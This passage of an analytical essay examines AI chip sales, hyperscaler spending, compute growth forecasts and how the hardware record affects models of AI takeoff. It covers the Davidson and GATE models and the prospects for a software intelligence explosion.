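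The companies' dependence on outside money would grow quickly, though. If both trends continued past the point where they cross, investors and lenders would have to cover 28% of capex after one year and 48% after two. Shareholders have already shown some unease. Meta's shares fell 7% after its October results and Alphabet's fell more than 12%.

Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) reports that S&P Global expects six large companies, including SpaceX, to spend more than their operations bring in during 2026 and 2027, and to recover by 2029. To recover, their operating cash flow must grow faster than their capex for a while. If capex could grow only as fast as operating cash flow has grown, and each dollar bought 30% more computing power every year, purchases of computing power would grow 1.6-fold a year.

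Companies have already committed to much of their spending for the next few years. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations, according to Platformonomics. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of commitments in its November filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annualized revenue for the quarter. Such contracts make a sudden drop in orders less likely, but Anthropic can honor its own only if its revenue keeps growing fast or investors keep funding it.

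### How long AI developers can outgrow the industry

The leading AI developers can also make a one-time gain by taking computing power from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, they will need the whole stock after 3.4 years.

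For them to keep growing fourfold a year after that, the whole industry's capex would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI does not predict a sudden stop, but it thinks this pace is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

OpenAI's targets imply a slowdown. Its data center capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, or about threefold a year. The company expects capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026) reports a target of 30 gigawatts by 2030. If the 2027 figure is 12 gigawatts, these targets imply growth of 2.5-fold a year until then and about 1.4-fold a year from 2027 to 2030. Computing power would grow somewhat faster, because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

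### Forecasts of chip production

Dean expected wafer shortages to slow growth in chip production from 1.65-fold a year to around 1.25-fold after 2027. He also expected chips to improve 1.35-fold a year, so the computing power produced each year would still grow 1.7-fold. Wafers became scarce in late 2025, earlier than he expected, but production in 2026 has still beaten his forecast. A shortage can therefore begin well before growth slows, while AI chip designers are still outbidding other customers for wafers.

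The *Europe 2031* scenario describes Europe's place in a world of advanced AI. In its compute forecast, Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues (2026) expect growth in the capacity of the world's AI data centers to slow from 3.4-fold a year historically and 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Capacity would still rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 in 2031.

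*Europe 2031* drew on newer work by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In 2025 the group forecast 435 gigawatts by 2030, and an earlier draft of *Europe 2031* gives the group's updated forecast as 300 gigawatts. The draft explains that the 2031 figure comes from fitting a logistic curve, which flattens as it approaches a ceiling. The final growth rate of 1.25 therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve. Its agreement with Dean's 1.25 is weak support for either figure, because both forecasts build on the AI Futures Project's work.

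Juijn and colleagues checked their total against the number of EUV machines. They assume about 700 machines by 2031, which could in theory make 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 onwards if they were used for nothing else. Adding 340 gigawatts would take 39% to 44% of that capacity.

Enverus, an energy research company, forecasts a smaller share of EUV work for AI. It estimates that AI accounted for 20% to 25% of the world's EUV work in 2025 and will account for about 30% by 2030, with most of the growth coming from new machines. Its central forecast is that factories will make 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. The 30 million H100e sold in 2026 draw roughly 12 gigawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. By this rough conversion, the central forecast implies that annual output will grow only 1.2-fold a year in gigawatts, or about 1.6-fold in H100e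 if chips do a third more work per watt each year.

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, made a similar argument about single training systems. The computing power of the largest system was set to grow about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year, while its cost grew 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought out of reach unless AI had become far more useful by then. If budgets stopped growing, computing power would grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

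A reply to Nesov's post bases its estimate on chip production instead of budgets, using the same growth factors as Dean's forecast. It multiplies 1.3-fold growth in chip production by 1.2-fold growth in chip efficiency, which gives about 1.55-fold a year. Nesov agreed that this was plausible for 2028 to 2045 if budgets kept growing 10% a year, but expected a crash in the early 2030s and then a recovery, not smooth growth. Both assumed a future without transformative AI, a scenario that Nesov did not consider especially likely.

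SemiAnalysis made the most recent forecast, in November 2026. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower revenue growth at AI developers, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centers. 456X Semi-AI's *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026) reports that the firm now expects spending on AI accelerators of $627 billion in 2027 and $796 billion in 2029. The 2029 figure is 41% lower than SemiAnalysis's forecast 11 days earlier, so forecasts this far ahead deserve little confidence.

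The table shows what some of these growth rates would mean for the stock. Each row starts from sales of 30 million H100e in 2026 and a stock of 50 million at the end of that year. Prices start at $14,300 per H100e, and a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year.

| Assumption | Sales in 2030 | Chip spending in 2030 | Stock at end of 2030 | Growth of stock in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
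| Sales grow 2.5-fold every year | 1,170 | $5.9 trillion | 1,950 | 2.5× |
| Sales grow 2.25-fold in 2027, then 1.69-fold a year (Dean) | 320 | $1.6 trillion | 750 | 1.8× |
| Spending follows SemiAnalysis's forecast | 180 | $0.9 trillion | 500 | 1.6× |

*Sales and stock in millions of H100e. The last row assumes steady growth in spending between 2027 and 2029.*

Continuing the current trend would require spending about 5% of today's world economic output on chips alone. But even in the lowest projection, the stock grows tenfold in four years. That projection may be too low, because 456X Semi-AI reports that SemiAnalysis cut its forecast mainly because of falling prices, including lower profit margins at Nvidia.

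### Longer lead times

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer has to wait at each level of investment.

| Main task | Investment in computing power | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
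| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI argues that investors facing uncertain returns will expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and wait for the results of each before paying for the next. If every tenfold increase adds a year to the wait, a developer on course for $1 trillion of computing power around 2030 would get there around 2035 instead.

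So far investors have not waited for returns. The calculation assumed that OpenAI's computing power would grow about 2.2-fold a year, based on its spending. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put compute spending growth at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Developers have also signed contracts years ahead without first seeing the returns. But neither company is yet large enough to need new chip factories of its own, and the estimated delays are longest at that scale.

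### The case for continued fast growth

Analysts have predicted a slowdown before. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* gave 36% as the common forecast for growth in the five hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026. By October 2026, the four largest spenders planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion that year, about 75% more than in 2025. For 2027, Platformonomics describes $1 trillion as likely, growth of about 37%, while Yicai cites an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion, growth of about 78%.

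Rapid revenue growth could also loosen the financing limit. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud revenue grew 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If operating cash flow grew 40% a year instead of 23%, companies could buy 1.8 times as much computing power each year without relying more on outside money. But operating cash flow rose only 10% that quarter, partly because of one-off costs such as a $5.2 billion European fine that Alphabet paid.

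New factories could raise the other limit, but mostly towards the end of the decade. Those that TSMC and the memory makers began in 2025 and 2026 will open between about 2027 and 2030. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes a similar pattern for electricity use, in which bottlenecks make the fastest near-term scenarios less likely but investment in relieving them could lead to higher growth after 2030. Equipment suppliers have become more optimistic. Kuo's *AI reshapes semiconductor growth curve* (2026) reports that an executive at Zeiss, which supplies optics for lithography machines, said the industry now discusses a chip market of $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion in 2030 instead of $1 trillion. Growth may therefore slow in the late 2020s and pick up again as factories open, which a logistic curve can't show.

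Better chips are a less certain source of growth. One commenter on Nesov's post worried that if chip sales stopped growing, chip research budgets would too, which would slow hardware progress. Another suggested that competition could remove most of Nvidia's profit margin and cut the cost of data centers by 30% to 60%. Nesov replied that this would save at most 2.8 of the 22 years, since margins can fall only once.

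AI might also speed up chip design and construction. xAI built the first Colossus data center in 122 days, when comparable projects usually took one to two years, so companies can build data centers faster even without AI. Epoch AI says robots and AI-planned projects could shorten lead times further but calls this very speculative. Chip factories will probably benefit later than data centers. ASML expects AI's effect on chipmaking to unfold over 10 to 15 years, according to TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026). Unless AI progresses much faster than ASML assumes, most of the chips sold by 2030 will come from factories that people planned and built in the usual way.

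## What the record changes in models of AI takeoff

Takeoff models treat hardware in three ways. Some use a path for computing power that the modeler sets in advance, year by year. Others calculate how many chips the economy would buy, given how much money AI can make. A third group holds the stock of chips fixed and estimates how far better software alone could advance AI within months.

Chip sales can be compared directly with the first kind of input and the costs and starting values of the second. Evidence about the third is indirect because the stock grew quickly every year from 2022 to 2026.

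Most of these models use effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result from half as many operations, effective compute doubles on the same chips.

### Davidson's model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as the first. He calculated how fast developers would cover that distance from three quantities:

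effective compute of the largest run = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the run

The last term is world spending on AI computation multiplied by the share that goes to the largest run. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the full version, in which AI also takes over tasks in hardware research, software research and the wider economy, so AI progress speeds up further AI progress.

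Davidson expected investment to grow faster once companies "wake up" to what AI could earn. He guessed that world spending would double every three years from then on. He based this on the growth of chip revenue, the time it takes to build a factory, and how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime. He expected operations per dollar to double about every three years at first, and faster later.

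At those rates, the computing power sold each year would grow fourfold, from 1.3 million H100e in 2023 to about 5 million in 2026. The industry will actually sell about 30 million that year. Davidson was right about price-performance but wrong about spending, which rose almost tenfold over those three years instead of doubling.

Davidson meant his rate to hold for a long time, though, since his median date for full automation was 2043. An early boom therefore doesn't refute it, and SemiAnalysis now expects spending to grow more slowly than that rate between 2027 and 2029.

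Davidson also thought in 2023 that the largest training run's share of the world's computation could still grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, and that this room for growth would shrink to 10- to 100-fold by 2030. That looks about right so far, since the chips running in 2025 could perform roughly 300 times as many operations in the year as Grok 4's training took.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model predicted human-level AI in 2040 with his own settings, and predicts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. Both computing power and algorithms improved faster than he assumed.

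### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes hardware the result of a choice. An imaginary planner divides world output each year between consumption, chips, research and other capital, so as to make people as well off as possible over time. The stock of computing power then changes as follows:

change in stock = new computing power bought − 30% of the existing stock

Buying a lot at once costs extra, to represent bottlenecks in the supply chain. If *Q* is the stock, *n* the computing power added in a year and *H* the computing power a dollar normally buys, the investment needed is

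*I* = *Q* / (8*H*) × [(1 + 2*n*/*Q*)⁴ − 1]

with GATE's default settings. For small additions this is close to *n*/*H*, the normal price. For large ones the fourth power takes over.

| Input | Value in the model | Record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World spending on AI computation (Davidson) | doubles every 3 years | doubled about every 11 months from 2023 to 2026 |
| Operations per dollar (Davidson) | doubles every 3 years at first | doubled every 2.6 to 3.1 years |
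| Investment at the start of 2025 (GATE) | $200 billion a year | $120 billion on chips in 2024, $196 billion in 2025 |
| Operations per year per dollar (GATE) | 10¹⁸ | 0.6 × 10¹⁸ for a whole data center, 1.5 × 10¹⁸ for chips alone |
| Growth of that figure (GATE) | 27.5% a year | about 30% a year |
| Usable computing power at the start of 2025 (GATE) | 10²⁸ operations a year | 2.1 × 10²⁹ at full speed |
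| Loss of old chips (GATE) | 30% a year | chips typically last 3 to 6 years |

*Operations are at 16 bits in the GATE rows.*

Most of GATE's inputs are close to the record, but its starting stock of chips is well below it. Epoch AI took outside estimates of 1 to 3 × 10²⁹ operations a year, which fit the later sales data well, and cut them tenfold because it doubted that all the chips could go to AI training. Chips don't run at full speed in practice, but even at 40% of full speed, the recorded stock could perform about eight times as many operations as GATE's starting stock.

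GATE's low starting stock partly hides how much its cost equation overestimates the cost of rapid growth. In 2025 the industry added 13.8 million H100e to a stock of 6.8 million, about twice the existing amount. For growth of that proportion in one year, the equation gives a cost of about $780 billion with GATE's starting stock and about $17 trillion with the recorded stock, while buyers actually paid $196 billion for the chips added in 2025.

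GATE's expansion costs were far too steep for 2025. The cost equation uses the existing stock of AI chips to measure how fast the industry can grow, and leaves out the capacity that suppliers could shift from other products. As AI uses up that capacity, steeply rising costs become more realistic, so the equation may suit the late 2020s better than its starting year.

### Models that take hardware as given

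The AI Futures Project's newer model, from December 2025, estimates when AI will fully automate coding and how quickly it will then become superintelligent. For hardware, the model uses a projection of the leading AI project's computing power. The modelers expect growth in this computing power to slow as developers run into limits on chip production, investment and energy.

With median settings, the model gives December 2031 for an AI that outperforms the best human coders, five years later than the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks the delay down:

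| Change | Effect on the date |
| --- | --- |
| Less speedup from AI before it fully automates coding | about 2 years later |
| New estimates of other settings, mostly for trends in coding ability | about 1 year later |
| Slower growth of the leading project's computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year later |

Slower hardware growth accounts for at most one of the five years, and the modelers expect that slowdown in the future. The world's stock of AI chips has grown faster than *AI 2027* projected, so chip supply up to 2026 is no reason to expect a delay.

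METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, reduces the newer model's 33 settings to eight in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). At current rates of growth in computing power and algorithmic progress, the median simulation has AI doing over 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. If computing power grows more slowly after 2027, as most forecasters expect, the simpler model would presumably give a later date.

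### Computing power held by one developer

A takeoff begins inside a company, and a company's stock of chips can grow much faster than the world's. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* had the world's stock growing 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it growing 1.5-fold a year, so the company's own stock would grow 3.4-fold a year. Over three years, the company's stock would grow about 40-fold and the world's about 11-fold.

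OpenAI is the best case to check because it has disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from that capacity. An H100 requires about 1.3 kilowatts of server power, while a GB200 requires 1.8 but provides as much computing power as 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched what Nvidia had sold about a quarter earlier, and adds about 14% for other computing equipment.

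The results are 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, which is 3.7-fold growth in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025. The 2025 figure is close to Dean's forecast, which gives 1.56 million after one year of 3.4-fold growth from his starting figure of 460,000.

By these numbers, Dean was almost exactly right about the share. OpenAI's computing power rose from 5.7% to 8.5% of all chips sold, a factor of 1.5. The faster total growth came from the stock of chips, which tripled.

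That agreement depends on which estimate is used. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing power from the company's reported cloud spending, and got 506,000 H100e for the end of 2024 and 1.64 million for the end of 2025. On these figures, OpenAI's computing power grew only 3.2-fold in 2025, and its share hardly rose. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they describe a single date, while yearly spending has to be converted into a year-end rate.

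| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

*Computing power used by each developer, in millions of H100e, as Epoch AI estimates it.*

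Anthropic appears to have grown almost sixfold in 2025, but the two figures behind that estimate come from different methods. The first is based on Anthropic's cloud spending, and the second on a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, estimated Anthropic's power capacity. Anthropic's cloud spending rose only 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025.

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million running at the end of 2025. Google owned around 5 million H100e, but DeepMind, its AI lab, probably used less than half of that. A model that assigned all of Google's chips to a single AI project would overstate the project's computing power two- or threefold.

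Dean expected the largest two or three companies to have 15 to 20 million H100e each at the end of 2027. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts by then and all its new chips are GB200s, it will have about 14 million H100e. With more efficient chips, such as Rubin, it could reach Dean's range.

Even a developer's total computing power overstates how much it can use to improve AI. OpenAI used about half of its chips for research in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024. If the share fell from 65% to 50%, for example, its research computing power grew 3.5-fold while its total grew 4.5-fold. Dean expected the leading company in late 2027 to use 35% of its chips for research experiments and 20% for making training data.

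### How much the growth rate matters

In Davidson's simplest calculation, which leaves out AI's own help with research, a developer closes the first tenfold of the 10,000-fold gap by taking a larger share of the world's chips. The remaining 1,000-fold must come from more spending, better chips and better algorithms, which takes about eight years.

Davidson's eight years depend mostly on slow software progress. He assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every 2.2 years, whereas Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated gains of about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Using that rate in Davidson's calculation cuts the eight years to about three. Replacing only his assumed spending growth with the growth from 2023 to 2026 cuts them to about five.

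The same 1,000-fold distance can show how much an error in the hardware forecast matters. If computing power grows by a factor *h* each year and algorithms by a factor *s*, the time in years is

*t* = ln 1,000 / (ln *h* + ln *s*)

With *h* = 2.25 (Dean's rate for the stock) and *s* = 6, this gives 6.91 / (0.81 + 1.79), or 2.65 years. If hardware instead triples each year, as the stock did in 2025, it gives 2.4 years.

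| Growth of hardware per year | Algorithms improve 6-fold a year | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| 1.6× | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 2.25× | 2.65 | 3.6 |
| 3× | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 4× | 2.2 | 2.8 |

*Years needed for a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute. The example is illustrative and assumes constant growth rates.*

Changing hardware growth from 2.25-fold to threefold moves the date by about three months, or by almost six if algorithmic progress is slower. That difference in growth is larger than most errors in recent forecasts of the stock. Uncertainty about algorithms matters more, since halving *s* from 6 to 3 adds about a year at Dean's rate.

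The table also treats algorithmic progress as independent of hardware. If researchers need chips to find better algorithms, a hardware slowdown causes a much longer delay than the table shows.

### If computing power slows down

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this second case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure ability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. In their model, the horizon depends on effective training compute, and developers use more compute for experiments.

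One paper compares OpenAI's computing power for research and development with the time horizons of AI agents. Both grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate. In the paper's theory, growth in computing power causes the growth in time horizons, and the two growth rates are proportional.

If growth in computing power slows from fourfold to twofold a year, its growth rate halves on a logarithmic scale, so a time horizon that had doubled every four months would double every eight. Applying the same rule to the earlier example lengthens the delay. If hardware growth drops from threefold to 1.6-fold a year and algorithmic progress slows in proportion, the 1,000-fold rise takes 5.6 years, compared with 3.1 years if only hardware slows.

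The matching trends are weak evidence for the causal claim, because many things at OpenAI grew exponentially over those years, including its staff and revenue. The model also assumes that AI could not keep improving its own software at an accelerating pace without more chips.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. His account seems to make hardware less important. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, at most about a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, and some of these models advanced the frontier.

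But Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are consistent if developers find better algorithms by running many experiments, because the final training run can then be small even when the research behind it uses a great many chips. Kaplan's account is evidence against judging progress by the size of the largest run, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if a developer's stock of chips stopped growing.

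### Whether a fixed stock would hold back a software-driven takeoff

Once AI can do AI research, better software lets the same chips run more or smarter automated researchers, which improve the software further. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

The parameter *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Davidson's 2023 estimate for software was *r* = 1.25. At that value, each doubling needs 1.74 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes 87% as long. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.4 times as much research and takes 19% longer than the one before. When *r* is above 1, software progress accelerates even with no new chips, until it approaches the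 limits of what software can do.

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. It concludes that software has probably improved faster, which favors acceleration. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens if a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from computing power, but software's share was larger if Kaplan is right.

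The main objection is that those researchers had more chips to work with every year. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years. If some of the software progress came from larger experiments, an estimate based on the number of researchers overstates their contribution, and *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

How much AI labor can speed up research on a fixed stock of chips depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a research team spends half its time thinking and coding and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. AI that does the first half instantly only doubles the team's speed, however many copies the company runs. If output instead rises with the square root of each input, a thousand times as much AI labor speeds up research about 32-fold on the same chips. The first case is too pessimistic, because researchers can pick better experiments,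 run them at smaller scale or stop failing ones early. But some effects appear only in large models, so researchers still have to run large experiments to study them.

Davidson's own 2023 model includes this limit, since a shortage of computing power for experiments can slow its software progress. The AI Futures Project's model includes it too. In that model, as AI takes over coding, further gains in coding help less and less because the company is waiting for experiments. Better research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, can still speed up research. In 38% of simulations, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. With median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, and the company needs more computing power to keep up the pace.

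Two of the model's developers think it leaves out reasons for a faster takeoff. The model gives a 43% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years, which Eli Lifland raised to 60%. He expects companies with vast amounts of AI labor to move to research that needs fewer experiments, and he expects AI to speed up chip design and production. Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that a late takeoff could be extremely fast because so many chips will have accumulated by then.

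The record gives some support to Kokotajlo's point. In a takeoff that lasts months, the number of chips at the start matters more than how fast that number grows. Over six months, a stock that grows 2.25-fold a year reaches 1.5 times its starting size, and one that grows threefold a year reaches 1.7 times, a difference of 15%. The stock at the end of 2026 will be about a quarter larger than Dean forecast. The capacity to run AI agents, which is a closer measure of the number of AI researchers a company could employ, has grown even faster.

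New factories would come too late for such a takeoff, but a developer could get more computing power much sooner by renting chips that others already have. Epoch AI reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, equal to a quarter of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A developer with 10% to 15% of the world's running chips, as OpenAI has, could in principle expand seven- to tenfold using only existing chips, if it could outbid every other user and their contracts allowed it.
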